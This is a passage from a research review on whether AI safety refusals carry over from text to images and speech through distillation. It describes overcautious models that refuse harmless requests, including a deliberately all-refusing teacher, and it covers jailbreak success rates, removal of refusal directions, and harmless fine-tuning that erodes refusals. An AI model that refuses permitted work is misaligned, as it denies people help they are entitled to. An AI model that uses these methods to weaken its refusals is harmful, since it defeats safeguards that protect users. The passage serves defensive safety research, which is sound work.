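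Weighting by confidence could make omissions from captions more harmful. In the earlier example, a camper photographs a charcoal grill in a closed tent. If the caption leaves out the tent, the text teacher might assign a 95% probability to explaining how to keep the grill burning. The vision teacher detects the tent but is less confident, and might assign explaining a 30% probability. If we treat the answer as a single choice between explaining and warning, the entropy is 0.20 nats for the text teacher and 0.61 nats for the vision teacher. At τ = 0.5, the setting that worked best in *H-OPD*, the vision teacher's weight is only about 0.30. The combined target is to explain 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a plain average.

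Before training, another model checked whether the descriptions were correct, and the final set kept 55,000 of about 123,000 examples. A description that leaves out the tent could still pass, because nothing in it is false. *H-OPD* acknowledges that incomplete descriptions can weaken the text teacher and that a confident teacher can be wrong.

*LEGO-OPD* (2026) combines a language model and a vision model differently. The language model supplies probabilities based on the question and the answer so far, and the vision model supplies a ratio that adjusts them according to the image. This might handle the tent better, because a vision model that detects it could raise the probability of a warning even when the language model is confident.

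### Effects on hearing and seeing

Because the text omits voices and visual details, training could make the student worse at tasks that need the raw input. Wang and colleagues and *CORD* checked for this with versions of MMAU, a set of questions about recordings. The table gives percent accuracy before and after training. The test versions and scoring differ, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

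| Source | Student | Music | Sound | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni | 70.36 → 69.16 | 81.38 → 80.48 | 70.87 → 73.27 |
| *CORD* | Qwen2-Audio | 58.98 → 60.18 | 64.74 → 64.44 | 58.73 → 55.42 |

Music and sound scores changed by about one point or less. Speech scores rose in one model and fell by more than three points in the other, though *CORD* discusses only the music and sound results. The paper's forward-KL baseline lost about three points each on music and sound and almost six on speech.

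In X-OPD, the MMAR score fell by 2.0 points, from 71.3% to 69.3%, compared with about 11 points for each baseline. The loss in performance was slightly larger with spoken prompts than with typed ones. The training method therefore mattered far more than whether the teacher and student received different inputs.

Adding tasks that require listening may limit the losses. Wang and colleagues mixed in 6,181 questions about everyday sounds, which raised the sound score to 84.08%, above its level before training. The music score fell further, to 68.01%, so the extra questions helped only with some kinds of audio.

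The two later speech models are weak on such tests. The model by Hsu and colleagues scored 62.50% on MMAU, compared with 76.63% for the best model in their comparison, and iFlytek's scored 57.90% on MMAR, compared with 74.00% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash. But distillation may not explain these gaps, because neither group reports scores from just before and just after it, and both models differ in many other ways from the models they were compared with. The *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* mentions small improvements on some listening tasks after distillation.

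For images, the reported drops in performance are small. The model by Xu and colleagues answered 71.7% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 67.9% for a version of LLaVA-1.5 built on the same language model. Its scores for recognising objects in pictures stayed within 0.3 points. Sun and colleagues report largely stable results on MMMU-Pro, the exam questions with pictures. *H-OPD* also tested its models on HallusionBench, which measures errors caused by misleading images or wrong assumptions. Adding the text teacher lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 60.9 to 59.3 but raised the smaller model's score by one point.

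These tests may miss the losses that matter most for safety. Their questions are directly about a sound or picture, whereas a safe assistant has to notice a child's voice while answering a question about something else. Qwen3-Omni usually recognised a child's voice when asked but seldom acted on it. Distillation could remove the little caution it showed without lowering its MMAR score.

Even a teacher that sees the image may not make the student use it more. *Visual-Advantage On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the teacher to measure how much the tokens in a student's answers depended on fine detail in the image. During ordinary on-policy distillation, this dependence barely changed, because most tokens in an answer follow from the words before them. The paper's method finds the tokens that need the image by comparing the teacher's scores for the original image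 and a degraded copy, which a teacher that reads only text cannot do. With this method, the student's dependence on visual detail rose steadily, and its results improved on every benchmark.

### Converting the input to text at every use

Instead of training a student, developers can transcribe each recording or image when it arrives and have a model answer the transcript. Sun and colleagues tested this with images of text, having the same model copy out the words and then answer them as a new typed question. The table directly compares this method with distillation for Qwen3-VL-8B, showing accuracy in percent on maths problems.

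| Test | Image, no training | Image copied out as text | Image, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 30.71 | 94.77 | 92.72 |
| School science questions (ARC) | 91.04 | 71.50 | 91.89 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 71.01 | 73.61 | 72.70 |

Conversion did slightly better than distillation on maths and general knowledge, but it lowered accuracy on the science questions by almost 20 points. It also reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy on images of maths problems from 96.51% to 68.16%. Several models solved none of the programming tasks after conversion, perhaps because they lost the indentation when copying out the code. Copying out the text and solving the problem have to be separate steps. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to do both in a single reply, its accuracy on maths problems was only 17.97%.

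If the only aim is to keep a text model's refusals, transcribing clear speech or images of text for it to answer is a strong alternative to distillation. This needs no training pairs, and the transcript can't contain facts the system couldn't perceive. But the answering model never receives the audio, whereas a student that learned from transcripts still does, so developers can train it further to make more use of the voice.

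## Experiments on whether safety itself crosses from text to images and speech

The proposal's fourth premise is that a student matching its teacher on the training pairs will also respond safely to real images and speech. A direct test needs a teacher that reads a text rendering, a student that receives the raw input, and a measure of safety, which most of the methods described so far lack.

A search of papers posted since mid-2025 found no direct test in which the student was weak at refusing harmful requests to begin with. The speech model that Wang and colleagues distilled already refused almost all harmful requests. *ParaBridge* made a speech model safer with a teacher that read transcripts, but the danger was in the voice or the background and was labelled with tags in the transcripts. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from teachers that read text alongside the image, and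 from safety training that uses no real images.

### Teachers that read notes or captions

In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 1,447 image-request pairs. The frozen teacher received each pair plus a written note on what the image and request show, how they relate and what remains uncertain, while the student received only the pair. An answer succeeded only if a judge gave it the top safety score and at least two out of three for helpfulness. The table shows the percentage of successful answers on three of the test sets.

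| What the teacher reads besides the image and request | Risks from image and request combined | Harmless requests that look risky | Requests whose safety depends on the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.9 | 29.3 | 39.0 |
| Nothing | 46.1 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| A note about a different example | 43.6 | 31.0 | 35.5 |
| An older note that may guess at motives | 41.7 | 12.6 | 38.0 |
| The correct note | 53.5 | 37.0 | 39.0 |

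In the maths experiments described earlier, solutions to the wrong problems often worked as well as solutions to the right ones. Here, swapping the notes removed nearly all of the gain on combined risks, so the student did learn from the content of each image's notes. Success also rose on harmless requests, which would not have happened if the student had only become more cautious.

Two other results are less favourable. On BeaverTails-V, a further test set, swapped notes raised success from 31.0% to 40.5%, about half the gain from correct notes. In the last column, where the setting determines whether a request is safe, even correct notes only matched the untrained model. The teacher also always had the image, so the experiment tests only what text can add to an image, not whether text can replace it.

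Xu and colleagues came closer to the proposal with text-guided alignment, though their best results relied on giving the model retrieved text at inference. Giving LLaVA-1.5 such text did not significantly improve its safety, so the text alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the training and the text worked together, so it is hard to tell how much the model could rely on the image to respond safely.

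### Safety training with text alone

If a language model handles text and images with the same weights, safety training on text might be enough for both. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested this with textual unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers using typed examples only. They updated the language model and left the image encoder and adapter unchanged. The loss was

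L = −0.5 · L_harmful + L_refusal + KL( p_original ‖ p_updated ).

L_harmful is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer to a harmful request, and L_refusal is the negative log-probability of a refusal to the same request. Lowering L therefore makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. The KL term, computed on harmless requests, keeps the model's other answers close to what they were.

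The table gives the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent, on two sets of attacks that combine images and text.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailbreakV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.69 | 37.50 |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.52 | 1.79 |
| Unlearning, images of harmful text | 28.47 | 21.03 |
| Fixed refusals, images of harmful text | 61.11 | 38.22 |
| Fixed refusals, varied images and text | 7.86 | 6.79 |

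Text-only unlearning had the lowest rates, and unlearning with images took up to six times as much computation. But the training sets differed, and fixed refusals did almost as well on the first test once the images and text were more varied. Variety may therefore have mattered more than the input channel.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, later applied textual unlearning to the same model. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, fell from 29.82 to 0, and it tended to repeat itself. Chakraborty and colleagues, however, had reported that the method preserved general ability. If a model's answers are broken, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that it has learned to refuse.

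Hu and colleagues also tried gentler text-only methods, which still seemed nearly sufficient even without damaging the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers to typed requests left LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score at 30.64 and made 96.4% of its answers safe on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests with images. Training on image-text pairs made 99.2% safe.

### Questions that give away the picture

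Hu and colleagues suspected a flaw in the benchmarks. In many of them, the typed question reveals the danger in the picture. For example, a picture of a gambling website comes with a request for steps to set one up. A model can refuse the request without using the picture.

To measure the problem, they ran a safety classifier J on each question with its image and again on the question alone. They call a pair leaky if

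J(question, image) = J(question) = unsafe.

In four common benchmarks, 97% to 99.7% of the pairs that the classifier judged unsafe were leaky. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that safety training on text carries over to pictures.

They then built VLSBench from 2,241 pairs of questions and images in which the question is harmless by itself. One question asks about discreet ways to transport items while travelling, and its image shows a suitcase of what appears to be contraband. A language model rewrote harmful questions so that the text no longer revealed the harm, and then models and people removed pairs that did not match or were not dangerous. An answer counts as safe if it declines or warns about the danger. The table gives the percentage of safe answers. The two tests used different judges, so scores are comparable only within a column.

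| Model and training | SafeBench | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 50.61 | 6.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | 96.40 | 13.99 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images and text | 99.20 | 21.26 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 87.20 | 13.77 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.80 | 67.42 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, images and text | 100.00 | 78.39 |

When the question doesn't reveal the danger, training on images and text has a clear advantage, and Hu and colleagues conclude that it is preferable. But in Qwen2-VL-7B, the newer model, text-only training still gained 54 points, compared with 65 for image-text training. Questions that reveal the danger can't explain the text-only improvement.

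General caution might explain the text-trained model's score on VLSBench. The benchmark contains only dangerous image-text pairs, so a model that warned about everything would score 100%. When Hu and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompt, Qwen2-VL-7B's score on 500 of the pairs rose from about 14% to between 53% and 56%, depending on the instruction. The text-trained model may have learned a similar general tendency to warn. Measuring how often it also warned about harmless pictures would have helped to settle this.

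In another experiment relevant to the teacher, they replaced each image in 200 pairs with a caption. Qwen2-VL-7B's safety rate rose from 16.0% to 22.5%, but InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 17.0% to 11.5%. Two text-only models reached 22.0% and 33.5% with captions. By net flip rate, captions would make Qwen2-VL-7B a slightly better teacher of itself and InternVL2.5-8B a worse one. As teachers, all four models would still give mostly unsafe answers.

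These models are older, but the difficulty persists in more recent work. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that existing methods fail to bring out a model's awareness of danger when the text and image are harmless separately but unsafe together. A text-reading teacher still has to connect the caption to the question, so converting the image to text doesn't remove the hardest step.

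### Training on inputs that only the model recognises

*SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) moves the harmful part of a request out of the text without collecting any images. It starts with harmful text requests that already have safe answers. A language model finds the harmful phrase in each request, such as the name of a weapon, and replaces it with "this product" or "this activity". SEA then creates a set of encoder outputs that the multimodal model will treat as a picture of what the phrase named.

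It begins with the encoder's output E for a blank image. The model's weights stay fixed while E changes to minimise

−½ Σₖ ln p( yₖ | xₖ, adapter(E) ), k = 1, 2.

One question, x₁, asks what the image shows, and its target answer, y₁, names the harmful thing. The other, x₂, asks about the image's style, and its target is a style chosen at random to make the results more varied. No person could see anything in E, but the model describes it as, for example, a drawing of a bomb. Producing each E takes up to 24 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Ordinary safety training then pairs E and the cleaned question with the safe answer to the original typed request.

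This resembles off-policy distillation from text, with written answers in place of the teacher's probabilities. It also avoids two of the problems with renderings, because E contains whatever the model needs to describe the harmful thing and little else. The model must still generalise from artificial inputs to real ones. Lu and colleagues report that SEA made an image model, a video model and an audio model significantly safer against harmful content in those channels.

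Their new video and audio tests, however, use much the same format as the training data, with a harmful phrase in one channel and a cleaned instruction in the other. Before training, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 14.7% of typed requests and 7.7% of fully spoken ones, but to 24.1% of those in which only the key phrase was spoken. Success with split requests therefore wouldn't guarantee success with ordinary speech.

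### Refusal directions from text

Another remedy changes the model's hidden states while it answers instead of training it. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a refusal direction r from typed requests alone and strengthened it in each hidden state h:

h′ = h + α (h · r) r.

Setting α = −1 gives the removal that Foo and Lee used to weaken refusals of spoken requests. Positive values amplify any refusal signal already present. D'Incà and colleagues tested the method on three image models by asking them to caption safe and unsafe pictures. At the vast majority of layers, the models declined more of the unsafe pictures than of the safe ones, so a direction learned only from text partly separates the two.

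Amplifying the refusal direction also greatly increased refusals of harmless images. At one layer of Gemma3-4B, the model refused 96.4% of them. The hidden states for images pointed partly along the refusal direction whatever the image showed, so amplifying that direction pushed nearly every image towards refusal. This may also explain why a blank image made several models more likely to refuse typed requests in the tests by Li and colleagues.

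To correct for this, D'Incà and colleagues subtract the average hidden state for randomly coloured images before measuring the refusal signal. They strengthen the signal only if it is still positive, and they limit how much they change it. The corrected method raised refusals of disguised harmful video requests by 59.4% in Qwen3-VL, and they report that it preserved the models' performance on ordinary tasks. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a similar trade-off in a larger Gemma model, where an uncorrected direction gave strong safety scores but made the model less useful.

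The partial success suggests that part of a student's refusal mechanism can already work on images. It also shows how distillation could teach the student to treat any image as a reason to refuse. The student can lower its loss this way if the harmful training examples have images and the harmless ones are mostly typed. The training set therefore needs harmless images as varied as the harmful ones.

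### Safety that survives later training

Developers often train a model further after its safety training, which can undo its refusals even when the new examples are harmless. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make image safety survive this further training by using SafeLM-1.7B as the teacher. SafeLM-1.7B is a small text-only model with safety built into its first round of training. Its developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles.

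The student was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which reads images and had already received ordinary safety training on VLGuard, a set of images and requests. During distillation, the student answered text-only prompts, and SafeLM scored each token of its answers. Training also continued on VLGuard and general image questions to preserve the student's visual abilities, with the image encoder unchanged. Shang and colleagues then trained the models on ScienceQA, a set of harmless science questions with pictures, and tested them again on harmful VLGuard prompts. All figures in the table are percentages.

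| Safety training | Harmful answers before ScienceQA | Harmful answers after | Accuracy on ScienceQA | Accuracy on questions about text in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.96 | 46.83 | 80.66 | 75.50 |
| VLGuard | 0.00 | 33.26 | 80.02 | 64.56 |
| VLGuard and text teacher | 0.00 | 8.82 | 79.87 | 74.50 |

The teacher could not have lowered the initial rate of harmful answers, since VLGuard training alone had already brought it to zero. The model without the teacher later lost about a third of its refusals, measured by harmful answers, compared with about an eleventh for the model with the teacher. This is evidence that safety behaviour learned entirely from text can protect a model's responses to images.

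SafeLM, the teacher, scored the student only when the student saw no images, and it never received a caption or transcript of anything the student saw. The examples with images came from VLGuard, which already supplied safe answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether a student would learn to decline a picture because its teacher had declined the caption.

It is also unclear why the refusals lasted. The model trained with the teacher received extra training on general image questions, which may have helped preserve both its refusals and its ability to read text in images. A fairer comparison would give the other model the same extra training without SafeLM's scores.

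The safety-trained models may also have relied on familiar wording. Shang and colleagues followed the evaluation method of *Safety Mirage* (2026), in which Chen, Yao and colleagues examine how spurious correlations undermine the safety training of image models. If a certain phrase usually precedes a refusal in training, a model can learn to refuse the phrase without checking the picture. It may then answer a harmful request phrased differently and refuse a harmless one that contains the phrase. Both of Shang and colleagues' safety-trained models were trained and tested on VLGuard, so the initial zeros may partly reflect this reliance on wording. VLSBench removes giveaways about the harm, but a model could still learn other habits from the style of its questions.

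### On-policy and off-policy training

Shang and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy distillation only in text. They trained SmolLM2-1.7B in several ways, measured the attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests, then trained it on maths problems and measured the rate again.

| Safety training | Before maths training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no teacher | 2.58% | 14.16% |
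| Ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| SafeLM teacher, off-policy | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| SafeLM teacher, on-policy | 0.16% | 5.16% |

The two students of SafeLM looked almost equally safe before the maths training, but their safety differed threefold afterwards. Durable safety required both SafeLM as the teacher and on-policy training. The on-policy student also avoided SafeLM's weakness in other subjects, averaging 48.2% on general tests, compared with 27.4% for a version of SafeLM trained to follow instructions.

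The on-policy version used reverse KL and the off-policy version used forward KL, so both the switch to on-policy training and the change in KL direction could have contributed to the difference in results. When 10% of the later training examples were harmful, attacks still succeeded 51.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% after ordinary safety training. At 20% or more, the advantage disappeared.

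Akhondzadeh and colleagues offer a reason why off-policy safety might be fragile. Let r(w) be the probability that a model eventually refuses after writing the partial answer w. Then

r(w) = Σ_v p(v | w) · r(w followed by v),

summed over every possible next token v. This probability depends only on what the model does at w and later. Since training on fixed refusals never reaches "Sure, here are", two models could have exactly the same training loss even though one always turns back from there and the other never does.

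The proof assumes that a model's probabilities after different partial answers can vary independently. Real models use the same weights for all of them, so training on one partial answer also changes the probabilities after others. But the predicted weakness still appeared when Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced models to begin with the first words of 59 harmful answers. Their on-policy student switched to refusing more often than a model trained on fixed refusals, at every length of forced opening they tried.

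The image and speech results of Cao and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues concern abilities other than refusal, and neither set of results shows how long a refusal learned in either way would last.

### Harmless speech that weakens refusals

Distillation can itself weaken a model's earlier safety training. Most of the speech methods described earlier train on harmless questions, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on only harmless recordings weakened refusals in three kinds of audio model, across four training sets and two safety tests. Which recordings did the most harm depended mainly on their meaning in some models and on their sound in others.

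The models still detected harmful content but stopped refusing it. Their audio encoders had not changed, so the training had not simply made them worse at encoding audio. This fits the suggestion that LLaMA-Omni refuses so little because its spoken training examples were all helpful. A text-reading teacher could counter this by supplying refusals for harmful speech, but only if the training set includes such speech.

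Filtering the training recordings and adding a safety instruction when the model was in use each brought harmful answers close to zero. The instruction needs no training, so any distillation method for restoring refusals should have to outperform it, or match it with fewer needless refusals.

### A test that would separate the explanations

After training, a student might decline harmful images more often because it learned to understand their content, because it became more cautious in general, or because it picked up cues in the questions. Text-only training might have produced the same improvement. An experiment can separate these possibilities if it controls what the teacher reads and which questions appear with which images.

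Experiments should use a student that responds much less safely to speech or images than to text. LLaMA-Omni declines 98% of blunt requests when they are typed and 11% when they are spoken. For images, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking declined only 10% of the harmful ones in tests by Li and colleagues, but developers would first have to check that it responds safely to the captions, because a student that perfectly imitated an unsafe teacher would also be unsafe. Qin and colleagues measured the teacher's safety for translation and found that, before any training, the teacher's extra text lowered the attack success rate in Qwen-3-8B from 21.7% to 5.7%.

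Each question about a picture should appear twice, once with a dangerous scene and once with a harmless one, like the two photographs of the grill. The questions should also pass the text-only reader test from *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which means that someone who reads only the question should find it completely innocent and answerable. In speech, the danger is usually in the words, so the equivalent is a dangerous request and a harmless one that differ as little as possible. *SARSteer* (2025) builds spoken pairs of this kind.

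The main score should be the share of pairs in which the student responds safely to the dangerous version and helps with the harmless one. For pictures, this exposes a student that relies on the question. If it ignores the picture and refuses with probability p, it gets both answers right with probability

p(1 − p) ≤ ¼.

General caution raises p but can never lift the score above 25%. A model that always refuses scores zero.

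Five versions of the training would then use the same examples and the same amount of computation. In each, the teacher would be a frozen copy of the student, given a short instruction to be safe without refusing needlessly.

| Version | Teacher receives | Student receives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rendering | Text rendering of the input | Raw input |
| Swapped rendering | Rendering of another input that calls for the same decision | Raw input |
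| Label | Raw input and a note that the request is safe or unsafe | Raw input |
| Instruction only | Raw input | Raw input |
| Text only | Text rendering | The same text rendering |

If correct renderings beat swapped ones, the student has learned from their details. If correct renderings do no better than labels, the text is useful mainly for sorting examples that nobody has labelled. If they only match the instruction-only version, the teacher gains nothing from reading text instead of using the raw input. If text-only training does equally well, developers can skip the images and recordings.

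Developers could compare on-policy with off-policy training by repeating the correct-rendering version with teacher-written answers and the same KL divergence, so that the two versions differ only in who wrote the answers.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how the student behaves outside the training set. All versions could train on generated pictures and synthetic voices. They could then be tested on new examples of the same kind, and afterwards on phone photographs and recordings of people with various accents in noisy rooms. The drop in safety between the two tests would show how much of it fails to carry over. Only inputs that the student describes correctly should count, as in the work by Pan and colleagues.

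The last step is to train every student further on harmless images or speech and repeat the tests, because SafeLM's two students differed only after further training. With 1,000 pairs and scores near 50%, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is about 4 percentage points. Each version would also need several training runs, because that margin doesn't include variation between runs.

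## Which errors the student copies

The proposal's fifth premise is that the student learns the teacher's safe decisions without its errors, although the training loss rewards copying both. Whether the student copies an error depends mainly on what it can perceive. If the student can tell from the image or recording when the teacher will err, it can learn to err in the same cases. Otherwise, training averages the teacher's right and wrong answers to inputs the student can't tell apart.

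| Origin of the error | Example | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong transcript or caption | A speech recogniser hears "bomb" as "balm" | Depends on how often this happens among inputs that seem alike to the student |
| Misjudgement of a correct text | The teacher gives a dangerous dose because it doesn't know the drug is risky | The same mistake, since the student can recognise the same request |
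| Refusing too much | The teacher declines to explain how to kill a frozen program | The same refusal, if the training set contains such requests |
| Habits of style | The teacher writes long lists | The same style, in safe and unsafe answers alike |

Misjudgements of correct text are the easiest to predict. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Curse* that the more similarly a model handles audio and text, the more its weaknesses on text can carry over to audio.

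### When wrong transcripts cancel out

Suppose developers train on real recordings of harmful requests, and a speech recogniser writes the transcripts for the teacher. The teacher refuses 98% of the requests it reads correctly, but only 2% of those that the recogniser has turned into something harmless. If a share m of the transcripts is wrong in this way, the best student under forward KL refuses with probability

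(1 − m) · 0.98 + m · 0.02 = 0.98 − 0.96m.

With 5% of transcripts wrong at random, the student learns to refuse each request with probability 0.932. A student that always picks its most likely answer then refuses every request, so it copies none of the teacher's errors. A student that samples its answers complies with 6.8% of the requests. The teacher complies equally often, but mostly when the transcript is wrong, whereas the student can fail on any recording.

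Now suppose the recogniser mistranscribes 60% of the requests in one accent. The best student refuses harmful requests in that accent with probability 0.404. If it always gives its most likely response, it complies with all of them, whereas the teacher refused two in five. The student's most likely response changes from refusing to complying when half the transcripts are wrong. Reverse KL makes the more likely response more likely still, giving a refusal probability of 0.971 in the earlier case and 0.315 in this one.

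*Teacher's pet* (2021) reports that distillation made student image classifiers worse on the few hardest classes, where the teacher was often confidently wrong. The students could amplify the teacher's errors.

The example treats each answer as a single choice and assumes that the student learns only from the teacher, with enough data to match its average. It also assumes that the student can detect the accent but can't identify which recordings the recogniser got wrong. Real errors are less random. A recogniser may fail mostly on fast speech or on one unusual word, and the student can detect both. A recogniser with an overall error rate of 5% could still get one word wrong nearly every time, and the student could learn to answer requests containing that word.

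The student may also ignore the accent. If one recording in twenty has the accent and the recogniser gets 5% of the others wrong, 7.75% of all transcripts are wrong. The student would then refuse with probability 0.906 for every speaker. Ignoring the voice would protect the student from a fault in its training data here, although it was dangerous when a child asked about painkillers.

### How often recognisers get speech wrong

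Many training sets contain no transcription errors, because developers synthesise the speech from typed prompts, as Cao and colleagues did. Transcription errors become a problem when developers use real recordings, which they may need to teach the student to cope with real accents and noisy rooms.

Speech recognisers make far more mistakes for some speakers than for others. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. In each dataset they compared a standard US or southern British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English, and narrowed significantly over time in only two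 datasets. One new system's error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher than an earlier system's.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognisers, partly on recordings of US speakers reading the same sentences. All nine made the most errors for Black speakers. Even the most accurate got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers, compared with 2.8% for white speakers.

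A newer or larger recogniser isn't always better. Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented speech, compared with 13.2% for the smaller Whisper-medium. About half of Whisper-large-v3's errors were words nobody had said, and some changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's word error rate stayed between 4.4% and 8.0% across all six accents in the same test.

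These rates can't go directly into the example, because most word errors don't make a harmful request look harmless. If the harm depends on one word, and the recogniser gets that word wrong 19% of the time, the best student refuses with probability 0.80. If the harm depends on two words and an error in either hides it, the probability is 0.65, and it falls below one half only when there are four such words. A 60% failure rate is therefore an extreme case, though some of the older systems that Metzger and colleagues tested might reach it for some speakers.

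Average word error rates can understate how serious recognition errors are if the words that matter are harder to recognise. *Beyond WER* (2026) notes that few studies of accented speech measure how well recognisers capture names and similar terms, although these carry much of the meaning. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) sorts errors by the kind of word affected and found that corrupted names and severe garbling often occurred together in Nigerian speech. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that Whisper had more trouble with some categories of unsafe speech than with others, and suggests that the vocabulary or content of those categories is harder to recognise.

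A student may understand speakers whom a separate speech recogniser mishears. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models on harmful requests that volunteers recorded in their own voices. In five models, the difference between native and non-native English speakers was negligible or not statistically significant. The largest difference was in GPT-realtime-2, which more often gave non-native speakers answers that were "safe by accident", meaning harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request.

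The test could have missed some differences between accents, because only 18 people recorded the English requests and the judge read transcripts made with a version of Whisper. But if most speech models treat these speakers alike, training on faulty transcripts could create a gap between accents.

Comparable error rates for captions, broken down by type of image, seem to be scarce, but the same arithmetic would apply to them. If a captioning model calls a certain kind of weapon a tool in most photographs, a student that can recognise that kind of weapon can learn to treat it as harmless.

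### A teacher that refuses everything

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) deliberately use a teacher that refuses nearly all requests, harmful or harmless. To make this teacher, they find the refusal direction in a model's hidden states and add it at every token in a copy of the model. The original model then learns from the copy by on-policy distillation. The table shows the percentage of 805 ordinary, harmless instructions that each version refused, with refusals identified by set phrases.

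| Model | Before training | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2 | 96.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4 | 94.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1 | 100.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

The students still became safer, but the amount varied widely. The average attack success rate over seven tests fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B.

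This doesn't show that distillation separates good refusals from bad ones. The students trained on only 100 requests, all harmful, so they never received the teacher's answer to a harmless one. The loss was also limited to 50 tokens, such as "Sorry" and "illegal", so most of each model's predictions had no direct target. Li, An and colleagues don't report how often the students refused harmless requests without this limit, so it is unclear how much the choice of requests and the token limit each contributed.

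The test instructions were also easy to recognise as harmless; one asks how to clean a showerhead. *SafeSteer* doesn't test harmless requests that sound alarming, which the method of Akhondzadeh and colleagues had handled badly when trained without harmless examples. Still, its results suggest that developers can use an overcautious teacher if they train the student lightly and only on inputs they know to be harmful.

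The choice of tokens strongly affected what the student copied. In one experiment, Li, An and colleagues picked the 50 tokens from the original model's answers instead of the refusing teacher's, and most of them were line breaks. Llama-3-8B then learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing, and the attack success rate on one test rose from 1% to 75%. The student had copied style instead of the decision to refuse, the kind of error that the token filter of Liu, Sun and colleagues is meant to prevent.

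### Matching whole answers or single tokens

A student can also refuse far more often than its teacher. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. When training minimised the reverse KL divergence between complete answers, the student refused nearly all the harmless requests. When training compared the two models' predictions separately at each token, the student's refusal rates on both kinds of request moved towards the teacher's.

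To explain the difference, Strauss and colleagues show that matching complete answers has the same effect on each token as matching a distorted teacher:

distorted teacher(v) ∝ teacher(v) · exp( −D(v) ).

Here v is a possible next token, D(v) is the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's complete continuations after v, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Training therefore favours openings after which the two models' continuations are already similar, even if the teacher rarely produces those openings. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the continuations differ less after "Sorry" than after the start of a helpful answer.

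Suppose a refusal takes 40 tokens and a helpful answer takes 200, and the models differ by an average of 0.025 nats per token in both. Then D is 1 for the refusal and 5 for the helpful answer. A teacher that refuses 17.5% of the time becomes a distorted teacher that refuses

0.175 · e⁻¹ / ( 0.175 · e⁻¹ + 0.825 · e⁻⁵ ) ≈ 92%

of the time. The length of the answers alone accounts for the change.

When both models have the same input, this pull can fade as the student learns to match the teacher's longer answers. It might persist if the teacher reads a caption containing details that the student can't make out. Helpful answers would often mention those details, so the two models would still disagree on them, while a refusal needs no details at all. Developers who match complete answers might therefore get a student that refuses too many images. This is only a prediction, because Strauss and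 colleagues did not test a teacher and student with different inputs. The token-by-token score that Cao and colleagues use should avoid the bias, as long as training doesn't credit each token with the scores of later tokens.

The direction of the KL divergence affects how quickly a student loses its old errors. For example, a student might open its answer to a spoken harmful request with "Sorry" 0.1% of the time and "Sure" the rest of the time, while its teacher says "Sorry" 98% of the time. By the formulas of Strauss and colleagues, the push towards "Sorry" is then about 90 times stronger under forward KL than under reverse KL, because reverse KL multiplies the push by the student's own 0.1% probability of saying "Sorry".

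In one set of experiments, a model learned the names of new programming functions slowly with reverse KL, but forward KL and an equal mix of the two worked well. Reverse KL did as well or better when the student was already fairly competent. A model like LLaMA-Omni, which refuses few spoken requests, might therefore need forward KL or a mixture, at least at first.

### Less safe after learning from a safer teacher

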